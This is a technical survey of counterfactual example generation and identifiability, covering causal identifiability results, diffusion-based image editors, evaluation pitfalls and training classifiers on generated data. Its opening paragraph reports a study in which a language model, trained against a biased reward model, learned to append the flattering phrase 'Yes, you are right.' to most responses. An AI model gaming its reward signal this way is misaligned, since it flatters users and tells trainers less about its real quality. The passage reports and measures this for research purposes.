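In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) apply independence penalties to reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. In one test, they added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response in 80% of training pairs and to the rejected response in the other 20%. After training with an ordinary reward model, the language model used the phrase in all 50 sampled responses for 92.7% of test prompts. The marginal penalty lowered this to 62.6%, and the conditional penalty to 19.8%.

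Their causal diagram implies the marginal penalty, but the conditional one worked much better here, probably because they placed the phrase according to which response was preferred, so the label caused the irrelevant feature. On film reviews, though, the marginal penalty raised average accuracy from about 74% to 88%, while the conditional penalty lowered it to about 59%. So the choice of penalty still matters a great deal, and a plausible causal diagram may not be enough to make that choice correctly.

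Other recent work has returned to counterfactual examples. In *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025), Ma, Quinzan and colleagues test whether a trained model's diagnoses depend on attributes such as a patient's sex by generating altered images and comparing the predictions. On synthetic benchmarks, their test detected 96.1% of biased models but also flagged 22.0% of fair ones.

In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) leave the trained model unchanged and edit each new input. They show that, in the anti-causal setting, the model's log-odds for label 1 are the sum of an invariant part and a term that depends only on the shortcut. They use a second language model to write a version of the text for each value of the shortcut, then average the trained model's predictions over these versions.

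Suppose a shortcut appears in 90% of training texts with label 1 and 10% of those with label 0. If the rest of a text implies an 80% chance of label 1, the trained model predicts 97% with the shortcut and 31% without it. The simple average of the two predictions is 64%, whichever version the user started with. That average is too low, but it preserves the ranking of texts from least to most likely to have label 1. Weighting the two predictions by 74% and 26% would recover the correct 80%. But the right weights depend on the training distribution, and Matton and colleagues show that the trained model and unlabelled test data do not generally determine them.

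A third approach is to find the range of counterfactual answers consistent with the data. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) computes bounds on counterfactual quantities from observed data and a causal diagram. Braun, Daoud and Peña (2026), in *Symmetries of Counterfactuals*, describe every counterfactual mapping that fits the data, using additional recorded variables that affect the outcome only through its hidden cause. For some common families of causal models, they can then check whether the assumed family is consistent with the data by testing a single conditional independence.

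## When do data determine what a counterfactual example would look like?

Data alone never determine what a counterfactual example would look like. Two causal models can imply all the same observational and experimental distributions but different counterfactuals for a particular example. Determining a single counterfactual requires assumptions about the causal graph, hidden common causes and the noise. Generating counterfactual examples therefore requires the same kind of knowledge that a learner with one environment lacks, though that knowledge is sometimes easier to obtain for the generator than for the learner.

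### Abduction, action and prediction

*From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists the three steps of a counterfactual calculation: abduction (inferring the noise), action (changing the variable) and prediction (recomputing with the same noise).

Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference*, use brain scans as their example. Age affects both the volume of the brain and the volume of the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside it, and the ventricles are larger when the brain is smaller. Suppose the equations, in millilitres and years, are

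$$B \leftarrow 1400 - 4A + U_B, \qquad V \leftarrow 80 + 0.5A - 0.08B + U_V$$

where $A$ is age, $B$ is brain volume and $V$ is ventricle volume. A 70-year-old has a brain volume of 1,100 and a ventricle volume of 30. How large would the ventricles have been if the brain volume had been 1,000?

1. **Abduction.** The equations without noise give $B = 1120$ and, for the observed brain volume, $V = 27$. The noise terms are therefore $U_B = -20$ and $U_V = 3$.
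2. **Action.** Replace the equation for $B$ with $B = 1000$.
3. **Prediction.** $V = 80 + 35 - 80 + 3 = 38$.

The causal graph determines which variables stay fixed. Age stays at 70 because brain volume does not affect it. If the ventricles affected brain volume instead of the reverse, ventricle volume would stay at 30 when brain volume changed. With Gaussian noise, both directions fit the data equally well.

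Besides the equations, the procedure needs noise that we can recover from the observed values. This is easy here because each equation adds its noise. But suppose an outcome is $U^2$ without treatment and $U^2 + U$ with it, where $U$ is the noise. An untreated patient with an outcome of 4 could have noise of 2 or −2, so treatment would have produced either 6 or 2. Even if we knew the equations exactly, we could give only a probability for each outcome.

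A whole scan is harder still because it depends on both the recorded attributes and many unrecorded factors, such as the folding pattern of the cortex and the scanner settings. There is no short equation to solve for all of these, so researchers usually take the noise from a trained image generator.

### Two models that fit the same data

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives a small example of how a model can fit the data perfectly without the data determining the counterfactual. In two models, $U$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the outcome under action $a$ is $U$. Under action $a'$, the outcome is $U$ in one model and $1 - U$ in the other.

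The outcome is uniform under either action in both models, so both fit any dataset equally well. Yet if the outcome under $a$ was 0.2, the first model predicts 0.2 under $a'$ and the second predicts 0.8. As in the binary example of Fawkes and Evans, a randomized experiment would not help, because each case still gets only one of the two actions. Someone with no reason to prefer either model can minimize the worst-case error only by guessing 0.5, whatever the observed outcome.

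Even a generator that fits the data perfectly can produce the wrong counterfactuals. Suppose a generator turns noise $U$ into images and matches the data perfectly under both actions, $a$ and $a'$. If we replace $U$ with $1 - U$ for $a'$ only, the generator still produces each image as often as before, but it now pairs each image under $a$ with a different image under $a'$. *Counterfactual World Models* proves that, for any invertible generator, relabelling the noise separately for each action leaves the fit unchanged, provided the noise keeps its distribution.

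*The Causal Round Trip* (Wu, Wang and Li, 2025) addresses a different source of error. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, usually recover the noise behind an existing image only approximately. The paper's method recovers it exactly, so encoding an image and decoding it again returns the original. This is an improvement, but the paper's identifiability theorem requires only that the mechanism be invertible and that the recovered noise be independent of the causes. The example above meets both conditions. If the true outcome under $a'$ is $1 - U$, a model that treats the outcome as the noise recovers uniform noise under both actions and reconstructs every outcome exactly, but it predicts 0.2 where the truth is 0.8.

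Vishnubhatla and colleagues therefore distinguish abduction from inversion. Inversion finds some noise from which a generator reproduces the image. It counts as abduction only if the generator is the image mechanism of a causal model, and its guarantees then follow from that model's assumptions. A frozen generator pretrained for other purposes provides no guarantee.

### Keeping each case's rank

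The oldest way to get a unique answer is to assume that each case keeps its rank. Suppose a test score is Gaussian with mean 10 and standard deviation 1 without treatment, and mean 20 and standard deviation 3 with it. An untreated patient scored 12, two standard deviations above the mean. With the same rank under treatment, the patient would have scored 26.

The score would instead have been 22 if treatment adds the same amount to everyone, or 14 if it reverses the ranking. The data rule out the constant addition, because it would have left the spread unchanged, but they are consistent with both 26 and 14. Even equal spreads would not have proved the constant addition, since $U$ and $1 - U$ have the same spread.

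*Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah, 2023) states the conditions under which data determine counterfactuals for a one-dimensional outcome. We must know the outcome's direct causes, its noise must be independent of them, and the outcome must either strictly increase with the noise for all values of the causes or strictly decrease with it for all values. The second model above breaks the last condition because its outcome rises with $U$ under one action and falls under the other.

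No dataset of this kind can confirm the last condition, because an increasing function can turn any continuous distribution into any other, so the case for it has to come from knowledge of the system. In video streaming, for example, the noise is the hidden capacity of the network connection and the outcome is the download speed. More capacity means more speed at every video quality, so the condition is plausible. When Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues predicted what the speed would have been at a different quality, their mean squared error was 4% to 10% of the error of a standard simulator that ignores the effect of quality on speed.

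Streaming also has hidden confounding, because network conditions affect both the video quality a player chooses and the download speed it gets. One remedy is an instrument, a variable that is independent of the noise and affects the outcome only through the cause. If a company randomly assigns viewers different algorithms for choosing quality, the assignment is an instrument. The theorem requires the instrument to take at least as many values as the cause and to influence the cause strongly.

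Some mechanisms do not preserve ranks at all. For these mechanisms, *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) studies what else two models must share to agree on counterfactuals.

### A recorded variable that shifts the noise

Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues also have a result that doesn't need monotonicity. The mechanism only has to be bijective, meaning that when the causes are fixed, each noise value produces one outcome and no two noise values produce the same one. But the data must also include a variable $Z$ that accounts for any dependence between the noise and the causes, does not affect the outcome directly, and is associated with the noise strongly enough.

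In the example with $U$ and $1 - U$, suppose the cases belong to two equally large groups. In group 0 the noise $U$ has density $2(1-u)$, so low values are common, and in group 1 it has density $2u$, so high values are common. Over both groups together, $U$ is still uniform.

A noise value of 0.2 is four times as common in group 0 as in group 1, because $0.8/0.2 = 4$. No other noise value has this ratio. The mechanism is the same in both groups, so the outcome that this noise produces is also four times as common in group 0. The counterfactual for 0.2 is therefore the outcome under $a'$ with that ratio. This outcome is 0.2 if the first model is true and 0.8 if the second is, so we can now tell from the data which model is true.

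For one dimension, the formal condition is that

$$p_0(u)\,p_1'(u) - p_1(u)\,p_0'(u) \ne 0 \quad \text{for every } u$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the noise densities in the two groups and the primes are derivatives. Here the expression equals 4 everywhere. An outcome with $d$ dimensions needs $d + 1$ groups that differ enough. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove the result for causes that vary continuously, and Braun and colleagues show that the same condition works for discrete ones, such as a choice between two treatments.

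In a test with known answers, each case was a point on a hidden ellipse, and the task was to draw the rest of the ellipse. When a variable of this kind was recorded, the method's average error was 1%. Two ordinary generative models that did not use the causal structure had errors above 6,500%.

Like the two environments in IRM, the two groups provide evidence of a mechanism that stays fixed while something around it varies. A single environment can provide this evidence, but only if someone recorded the groups and has reason to believe that they do not affect the outcome directly. ZIN's auxiliary variable must meet similar conditions.

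### Outcomes with many dimensions

"Increasing" has no single meaning for an outcome with more than one dimension, and an image has thousands. Suppose an outcome has two coordinates. Under action $a$ the coordinates are independent standard Gaussians, and under $a'$ they have the same means and variances but a correlation of 0.6. One case has the outcome $(2, 1)$ under $a$. Each row of the table describes a mechanism that reproduces both distributions exactly.

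| Assumed mechanism | Outcome under $a'$ |
|---|---|
| Triangular, first coordinate first | (2.0, 2.0) |
| Triangular, second coordinate first | (2.2, 1.0) |
| Optimal transport | (2.2, 1.6) |
| First row with both signs reversed | (−2.0, −2.0) |

A triangular mechanism computes the coordinates in order, each from its own noise and the coordinates before it. Each coordinate is monotonic in its own noise. The first two rows differ only in the order. An order may make sense for age, brain volume and ventricle volume, but not for pixels.

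De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, avoid choosing an order by assuming that the image mechanism is the optimal transport map from a fixed noise distribution to the images with given attributes. This map turns one distribution into the other while moving points as little as possible, measured by average squared distance. They train a generator to approximate it. If there is no hidden confounding and the distributions have positive, bounded densities on bounded convex regions, exactly one such map exists for each set of attributes, so the counterfactual is unique. They extend the result to some cases with hidden confounding where an instrument or another suitable variable is available.

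Braun and colleagues show that this uniqueness generally holds only for a fixed noise distribution, so two users who pick different distributions can get different counterfactuals from the same data. With triangular mechanisms, the choice of distribution makes no difference.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also state that their counterfactual map preserves order in a multidimensional sense, meaning that the difference between two observed outcomes should have a positive inner product with the difference between their counterfactuals. This is not always true. Suppose one action turns the noise $(u_1, u_2)$ into $(u_1 - u_2,\; 2u_2 - u_1)$ and the other turns it into $(u_1, 9u_2)$, both of which are optimal transport maps. Two cases whose noise differs by $(0.3, 0.1)$ have outcomes that differ by $(0.2, -0.1)$ under the first action and by $(0.3, 0.9)$ under the second, so the inner product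 is −0.03. The counterfactual map is still unique, but rank preservation is not a general reason to trust it.

None of these methods has to recover the true noise. Replacing $U$ with $1 - U$ throughout a model and adjusting its equations to match leaves all its counterfactuals unchanged. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (Chen and Du, 2025) extends this idea to models with many variables. Two models are exogenously isomorphic if they share a causal order and a separate one-to-one relabelling of each variable's noise turns one model's noise distribution and equations into the other's. Such models have the same counterfactuals. Chen and Du prove that triangular mechanisms, a known causal order, independent noise terms and a positive density are enough to determine the model up to such relabelling.

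The approaches compare as follows.

| Approach | Graph | Hidden confounding | Mechanism and noise | Can data test it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank preservation, one dimension | Direct causes of the outcome | None, or an instrument | Outcome always moves the same way with the noise | Not without further variables |
| Bijective mechanism | Direct causes, and a variable $Z$ that acts only through the noise | Allowed if $Z$ accounts for it | One-to-one, with noise that varies enough with $Z$ | Partly, by comparing groups |
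| Triangular mechanisms (exogenous isomorphism) | Causal order of all variables and their components | None | Each component always moves the same way with its own noise | Only with informative groups |
| Optimal transport | Direct causes of the outcome | None, or a suitable extra variable | Optimal transport map from a chosen noise distribution | Only with informative groups |

### What a test can reject

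Braun and colleagues turned the comparison of groups into a test of a proposed mechanism. They use the mechanism to convert the outcomes under each treatment back into noise. Within each group, the noise recovered under the two treatments should have the same distribution, because the treatment did not change who was in the group. If the distributions differ, the mechanism is wrong or the grouping variable affects the outcome directly.

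In simulations with a two-dimensional outcome, any point in the plane was a possible counterfactual when there was one group. With two groups there were two possible points, and with four there was only one.

They then applied the test to a trial of HIV treatments, with about 1,050 patients on either one drug or two. The outcome was a pair of immune cell counts after 20 weeks, and they grouped patients by the same two counts measured before treatment. The test decisively rejected a mechanism that reversed one coordinate. It did not reject optimal transport or either of the two triangular orders, and it could not detect rotations of the noise by 10 degrees or less.

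That matters little for most patients in this trial, because the triangular and optimal transport predictions typically differed by only 0.15 standard deviations. They differed most for the few patients with a high count of one cell type and a low count of the other. The result also depends on the assumption that the earlier counts affect the later ones only through the patient's underlying immune state. The test cannot confirm this assumption, because a direct effect could happen to make a wrong mechanism look right.

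### A generator learned from the same environment

The binary example of Lin and colleagues has a single environment, where colour matches the label 85% of the time and shape matches it 75% of the time. If someone trains a generator on these data to turn red images green, how often should the label and the shape change too? In the table, red is the colour that matches label 1, and all three processes produce exactly the same training data.

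| Assumed process | Labels that change | Shapes that change |
|---|---|---|
| Shape causes the label, which causes the colour | 0% | 0% |
| Colour causes the label, which causes the shape, and ranks stay the same | 70% | 35% |
| Colour causes the label, which causes the shape, and noise decides whether each copy is faithful or reversed | 100% | 100% |

The 70% in the second row is the difference between the share of red images with label 1 (85%) and the share of green images with label 1 (15%). Half of the label changes also alter the shape, because the shape matches the label 75% of the time.

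A generator that only learns what images of each colour look like, with noise independent of colour, can't give the answer in the first row. Shape and colour agree in 67.5% of the data, so red and green images have different mixes of shapes. To turn one mix into the other, the generator must change the shape in at least 35% of cases. If the images are digits that someone tinted according to their labels, its "counterfactuals" reproduce the spurious correlation it learned from the data.

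Those examples would be useless as training data. Under the second and third processes, the recoloured examples with their new labels have the same distribution as the originals, so colour still predicts the label just as well. Under the first process, the recoloured examples keep their labels, so adding them removes the correlation between colour and label. Whether the generated data help therefore depends on the causal direction the designer supplied, which a classifier could not learn from this one environment.

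Even the right graph may not be enough to determine a counterfactual example. A generator meant to keep the label fixed could still turn a red 8 into a green 3, as long as it turned enough red 3s into green 8s to keep the proportions of 3s and 8s right. Ruling this out also requires an assumption about the mechanism.

### When a generator still helps

A generator can still be useful if its causal knowledge comes from outside the training data, most clearly when an attribute's mechanism is known. For example, someone who tints a grey digit knows which colour channels the tint affects, and can replace red with green without learning any noise. The counterfactual is then unambiguous, so one environment is enough.

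Labels for the attributes also help, though less. Komanduri and colleagues note that methods for controllable counterfactual generation usually assume these labels exist. In the brain scan example, a doctor can say that age affects brain volume and not the reverse, which is far easier than specifying how every pixel would change. The generator then only has to produce a scan of the same patient with the right volumes. But Vishnubhatla and colleagues assume that the causal graph is known and that a program can measure the attributes from the scan, and even then nothing guarantees that the unrecorded details of the image are correct.

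A generator also has to meet a weaker requirement for training an invariant classifier than for answering a counterfactual question. If the background of a cow photograph changes from pasture to beach, any beach will do, not just the one that would have been there, as long as the cow stays the same. This is because Wang and colleagues' causal invariant transformations only have to preserve the causal feature. In the first example, confusing 0.2 with 0.8 is harmless if $U$ describes the texture of the sand, but not if it describes the shape of the animal, so the designer still has to know which of the two it describes.

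Physical knowledge can also supply the missing assumption. *Counterfactual World Models* considers a boat that steers one way while a hidden current pushes it. To predict where a different heading would have taken the boat, the method starts from where it actually ended up and adds the difference that an ordinary predictive model predicts between the two headings. This is exact if the current pushes the boat equally whatever its heading. If steering and current act as separate forces, it is nearly exact over short periods, and halving the period cuts the unexplained share of the current's effect, measured as variance, to roughly a quarter.

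In four simulated systems, this raised the share of variance explained by the predictions from 38–46% to 86–96%, with no counterfactual training data. It can fail when objects collide or when the disturbance multiplies the action instead of adding to it, as when a worn motor delivers only part of each command. Ordinary data cannot rule out such interactions.

Without such knowledge, a model can report its uncertainty instead of a single answer. *CAFE* (2026) trains a predictor that gives a narrow range when the assumptions determine the counterfactual and a wider one when equally good models give different answers. *CaMeWM* (2026), a model of tumour growth for planning treatment, generates scans that a treatment could produce, without presenting any of them as the scan this patient would have had.

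*Computational Identifiability* (Bynum, Ranganath and Cho, 2026) defines a question as answerable if, given a stated prior over causal models, some estimator comes close enough to the truth with high enough probability. The answer 0.2 would be right 95% of the time if the prior gave 95% probability to the model where the outcome stays $U$, and half the time if it gave 50% to each model. More data would not change either figure.

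## How are counterfactual images and texts made, and how do they go wrong?

Nobody has the true counterfactual of a real photograph or review, so every practical method has to add causal knowledge. The methods differ in how much knowledge they need and in who or what labels the new example.

| Method | Causal knowledge that goes in | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed transformations, such as blur | Which changes leave the label alone | The original example |
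| Simulator | Every equation | The simulator's own equations |
| Separate generators for shape, texture and background | Which part of the image determines the class | The class requested for that part |
| Diffusion-based editor | A causal graph with labelled attributes, or the object's outline | The original example, or the graph |
| Rewriting by a language model | An instruction, plus what the model learned in training | The label requested, sometimes with a check by a classifier |

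Fixed transformations take the least work. With only one training environment, *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) applies changes such as blur, colour jitter and histogram equalization (which evens out the brightness levels) to the whole training set, and treats each altered copy as a substitute for an unseen environment. These changes do not break the link between cows and grass, because a blurred image of a cow in a pasture still shows both.

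Simulators can produce correct counterfactuals, but few real tasks have equations that anyone can write down and simulate. In the Pendulum dataset, the pendulum's angle and the light's position determine the shadow, so moving the light and rendering the scene again gives an image with the correct new shadow.

An early attempt to do something similar for photographs was Sauer and Geiger's Counterfactual Generative Networks (CGN), from 2021. As Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, describe it, CGN trains separate generators for shape, texture and background, then combines their outputs pixel by pixel:

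$$\text{image} = \text{shape} \odot \text{texture} + (1 - \text{shape}) \odot \text{background}$$

The shape is a mask that equals 1 inside the object and 0 outside it, and $\odot$ multiplies matching pixels. A user can request a cow's shape with a beach background. However, the method has the three parts built in and has no separate control for features such as hair colour or the thickness of a handwritten line.

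Diffusion-based editors are more flexible. Some replace everything outside the object's outline, and others change a labelled attribute and use a causal graph to decide what else should change. For text, a language model can rewrite an example so that a different label applies.

### Causal-Adapter

*Causal-Adapter* (2026) is an editor of the second kind. It builds on Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, without changing that model's weights. The user supplies a causal graph and images with labelled attributes. For photographs of celebrities, the graph has age and gender as causes of beards and baldness.

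Training has three parts:

1. Fit an equation for each attribute that has causes in the graph. The equation predicts the attribute from its causes and adds Gaussian noise.
2. Learn to turn each attribute's value into a vector that Stable Diffusion can use like a word in a prompt. An extra term in the loss keeps the vectors for different attributes apart.
3. Train a small added network, the adapter, which adjusts Stable Diffusion's internal signals to match the attributes.

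To edit an image, the method follows the usual steps of abduction, action and prediction. It runs the diffusion process backwards to find noise that would produce the image with its original attributes. It then changes one attribute, uses the fitted equations to update that attribute's effects, and generates a new image from the same noise.

The second part of the training matters because attributes are correlated in the photographs. With a plain adapter, adding a beard to a woman also gave her male facial features. The full method produced a bearded woman, which is correct under this graph because beards do not cause gender.

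### The inversion-free method

Vishnubhatla and colleagues ask whether an editor needs to recover the noise at all. Their generator is a flow model, which learns from straight paths between images and noise. A point on such a path is

$$x_t = (1 - t)\,x + t\,\epsilon$$

where $x$ is an image, $\epsilon$ is random noise and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. The model learns a velocity $V(z, t, c)$, the average direction in which paths pass through the point $z$ at time $t$ for images with attributes $c$. Inversion follows this velocity from the image to the noise using the old attributes, then returns using the new ones, $c'$.

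The inversion-free method adopts an existing technique from image editing. It starts at the original image and follows the difference between the two velocities:

$$dz_t = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[\,V(x_t + z_t - x,\; t,\; c') - V(x_t,\; t,\; c)\,\big]\,dt$$

At each step, the method adds random noise to the original image $x$ to get $x_t$, then shifts a copy of $x_t$ by the total edit so far, $z_t - x$. It computes the velocity of $x_t$ under the old attributes and of the shifted copy under the new attributes, $c'$. It then moves the edited image $z_t$ by the difference between the two velocities, averaged over several draws of noise. The causal graph still determines $c'$.

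If the old and new attributes are the same, the difference is always zero, so the generator's encoding of the image does not change. Inversion does not guarantee this, because the errors from taking a finite number of steps in each direction do not cancel.

Inversion and the inversion-free equation can disagree even with a perfect model. In the earlier test score example, an untreated patient who scored 12 would have scored 26 under treatment if they kept the same rank. With exact velocities and standard Gaussian noise, inversion gives 26, but the inversion-free equation gives about 23.7. Applying the inversion-free equation to every untreated patient would produce a standard deviation of about 1.9 instead of the 3 seen in treated patients, so the data rule it out in this case. The two methods would agree if both groups had the same spread.

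### Three tests of an edit

Researchers usually check whether the edit took effect, whether everything else stayed fixed, and whether reversing the edit restores the original. For the first test they measure the edited attribute, often with a classifier. For the second they measure the other attributes or use LPIPS, a score for how different two images look, where 0 means identical.

Vishnubhatla and colleagues used the same generator to compare the two methods on brain scans. The task was to enlarge each person's ventricles to the 95th percentile.

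| Test | Inversion | Inversion-free |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the requested change achieved | 82.1% | 46.8% |
| LPIPS from the original before any edit | 0.051 | 0.022 |
| LPIPS from the original after an edit and its reversal | 0.435 | 0.047 |
| Unstable outputs | 15 of 273 | 0 of 273 |

Inversion made more of the requested change, while the inversion-free method kept the scan closer to the original. Its 0.022 before any edit probably comes from encoding and decoding the scan. The reversal scores are hard to compare because a smaller edit is easier to undo, and a method that did nothing would get a perfect score. The guarantee for unchanged attributes does not cover reversal. In the test score example, reversing the inversion-free edit gives about 11.6 instead of 12.

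The same problem affects the second test. When Vishnubhatla and colleagues used one pretrained generator to edit photographs of celebrities, the inversion-free method almost never changed baldness. Its F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was 0.039, against 0.405 for inversion. Its edited photographs looked very similar to the originals only because the edit had failed.

### Why passing the tests is not enough

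An editor can pass all three tests and still produce the wrong counterfactual. The generator described earlier, which swaps 3s and 8s when it changes their colour, could swap them back when it reverses the colour change, restoring every image exactly. Measuring the digit's shape would reveal the error, but a similar swap could affect something nobody measures, such as the folding pattern of a brain's cortex.

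Vishnubhatla and colleagues prove a general version of this point. If two editors always produce the requested attributes, any score based only on the attributes before and after the edit will be the same for both, even if one of them replaces the person with someone else. LPIPS is supposed to detect such replacements, but it can miss them. One of their generators often returned nearly the same face whatever the original was, and neither the attribute scores nor LPIPS revealed this. A low LPIPS is also not always desirable, since thirty years of ageing should change a face a good deal.

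Simulated data allow a stricter test because the right answer is known. On the Pendulum data, *Causal-Adapter* had an average error in shadow length of 0.051 after the light moved. The error rose to 0.104 when the graph had a wrong arrow and to 0.235 with no graph. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas, 2026) reports a similar test on handwritten digits with known causal relations between digit, colour and thickness. When the researchers reversed the arrows in the generator's graph, the generator did as badly as the worse of two non-causal methods on each measure.

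### Correlated attributes change together

A generator trained on confounded data may change everything that tends to go with the requested attribute. Ibrahim and colleagues studied this with chest X-rays and three ways of choosing the new attributes. The "deterministic" method changes one attribute and fixes the rest. The "undirected" method resamples the others based on their statistical relation to the changed one. The "causal" method updates only the attributes that the changed one affects. In the assumed causal graph, age affects pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and both affect lung volume.

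Changing the effusion should not change the patient's age. In the edited X-rays, the estimated age was off by an average of 3.5 years with the deterministic method, 3.8 with the causal one and 9.7 with the undirected one. Patients with effusions are older on average, so removing an effusion with the undirected method also tends to make the patient look younger. The deterministic method fails when an edit changes the patient's age instead, because it keeps the effusion and lungs as they were even when they should change too.

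The same problem occurs with faces. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) reports that an earlier method put dark patches on some women's chins when it made the women look old, because age and beards are correlated among the men in the data. The method in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) follows the correlations in its training data by design. It removes make-up when it makes a face male, and tends not to add a beard to a woman because that combination is rare.

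Even a correct graph does not prevent this if the generator exaggerates every attribute at once. Many diffusion models use "guidance" to make the requested attributes more visible. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, write the resulting distribution of images as

$$p^{\omega}(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\, p(c \mid x)^{\omega}$$

where $\omega$ is the strength of the guidance and $c$ includes the attributes that are supposed to stay fixed. Suppose an editor adds a smile to an old person's face. Two candidate images are equally realistic and equally smiling, but one looks old with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.6. Without extra guidance ($\omega = 1$), the first is 1.5 times as likely as the second. With $\omega = 3$ it is 3.4 times as likely, so the smile comes with a noticeably older face. In one of Xia and colleagues' examples,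 a smile edit made the person look older and added glasses.

One remedy is to give the attributes that should change a stronger guidance weight than the rest. Changing the recorded sex in chest X-rays with standard guidance shifted the scores for other attributes by 10.7 points, and using separate weights reduced this shift to 0.6. The user still has to know which attributes should change.

### An editor guesses the most likely context

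Human editors and language models may consider only the most obvious reading of an example. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, call such an editor a "context-guessing machine". The paper's task is to predict whether a product review is helpful, which depends on its content, not on whether the reviewer liked the product. The reviewer's opinion and manner determine the review's tone.

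| Reviewer | Share of reviewers | Tone if they like the product | Tone if they dislike it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | 90% | Positive | Negative |
| Sarcastic | 10% | Neutral | Positive |

Half of the reviewers like the product, and a review with a positive tone has a 90% chance of coming from one of them. An editor who assumes that every positive review comes from someone who likes the product will rewrite the review with a negative tone and keep its "helpful" label. A model trained on the pair learns to treat positive and negative reviews alike. But if the reviewer disliked the product and was being sarcastic, the right counterfactual has a neutral tone, and the pair doesn't teach the model to treat neutral reviews the same way.

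In this example, the gap would close if the editor also had neutral reviews. These can only come from sarcastic people who like the product, so the editor would rewrite them with a positive tone. But only 5% of reviews are neutral, and a small dataset might contain none with the right content. Mouli and colleagues prove that in other causal models the gap remains even if the editor handles every possible input. They recommend giving editors all likely contexts, or drawing them at random in proportion to their probability.

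### The edit changes the label

When a designer copies the original label to an edited example, any edit that changes the true label produces a mislabeled training example. In the X-ray graph, lung volume is an effect of effusion, so changing lung volume should not change the effusion. But when Ibrahim and colleagues checked the edited images with a classifier, the effusion status had wrongly changed in 31% of cases with the causal method and 56% with the undirected one. Their deterministic method, which explicitly holds the effusion fixed, still changed it in 32% of cases. The errors therefore arose because the generator had not learned to draw the two features separately, not because of the graph or the requested attributes.

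An automatic check can remove some of these errors. *Macro* keeps a rewritten text for training only if a model assigns it the requested label. But this check can repeat the model's mistakes. A model that treats "horror" as a sign of a bad review might reject a correctly rewritten positive review of a horror film, which is the kind of example that would have corrected it.

### Edits leave traces

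Generated images often have small artifacts that a classifier can detect. These artifacts can become a new spurious feature if the designer adds generated images only for the rare combinations.

Suppose a dataset has 100 men and 100 women, and 90 of the men have label 1 while 90 of the women have label 0. To balance it, a designer adds 80 edited images of women with label 1 and 80 of men with label 0. Sex no longer predicts the label in the combined data. But a classifier that recognizes edited images can predict label 1 for men and label 0 for women in the real images, then reverse those predictions in the edited ones. It would be right on 340 of the 360 images, or 94%. On a test set of only real photographs in which sex is unrelated to the label, the same classifier would be right half the time.

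*Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* (2024) found such an effect in an image-captioning model. The researchers had balanced its training data with inpainted images, in which a generator fills in part of a photograph. The model tended to describe people in inpainted test images as women. Training only on generated images avoided the problem because every group then had the same artifacts. *From Fake to Real* (2023) keeps the two kinds of image separate by training first on balanced synthetic images and then on real ones.

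### Classifiers trained on generated images

The most practical way to test generated examples is to train a classifier on them and see whether it does better when the spurious correlation changes. Reddy and colleagues did this with a single confounded training set for each task. In the digit training sets, a digit's class matched its colour or texture 95% of the time, and digits from 0 to 4 were always thin and the others always thick. The test sets had none of these correlations. Their method, CONIC, uses attribute labels and a version of CycleGAN to learn how to change one attribute while keeping another fixed.

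| Features linked to the digit in training, besides thickness | ERM | CGN | CONIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 46.4% | 42.2% | 65.6% |
| Colour of digit and background | 43.3% | 47.5% | 92.4% |
| Texture of digit and background | 28.3% | 43.8% | 77.7% |

CGN was worse than ordinary training on the first task, so counterfactual images do not always help when the generator learns from confounded data. CONIC did much better, but it learns to change colour by comparing the usual examples with the 5% that break the pattern.

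Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest how much such exceptions matter. They selected X-rays so that most of the men were healthy and most of the women had an effusion, trained generators on this one biased set, and added generated images with the proportions reversed. They then tested the classifiers on unbiased data and scored them by AUC, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Share of images that fit the pattern | No generated images | Deterministic edits | Undirected edits | Causal edits |
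|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86.4 | 88.0 | 87.2 | 87.6 |
| 90% | 85.1 | 84.3 | 86.7 | 85.0 |
| 95% | 81.8 | 82.6 | 84.0 | 84.3 |

When every image fitted the pattern, the AUC was 50.3 without generated images and no higher than about 53 with them. The generator's training images included no men with an effusion, the combination it needed to generate.

The causal method scored only slightly higher than the undirected one, 81.7 against 81.5 averaged over all settings, including those with few labels. But this experiment was not a strong test of causal direction, because sex had no arrows to the other attributes in the graph. On a second collection of X-rays, the causal edits raised the AUC from 87.3 to 89.7.

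More realistic photographs have given larger gains, though the gains do not always come from the generator. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) cut out the object in each training photograph and used a diffusion model to paint four new backgrounds. They pasted the original object back in, kept its label, and discarded images in which a detector could no longer find the object. They first trained the classifier to give similar internal representations to different versions of the same object, then trained it with GroupDRO, which concentrates on the group with the highest loss and needs group labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

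| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift (cats and dogs) | NICO++ (foxes and wolves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8% | 61.3% | 74.9% |
| GroupDRO on the original images | 91.6% | 67.1% | 76.1% |
| Yadav and colleagues' full method | 92.5% | 81.7% | 87.4% |

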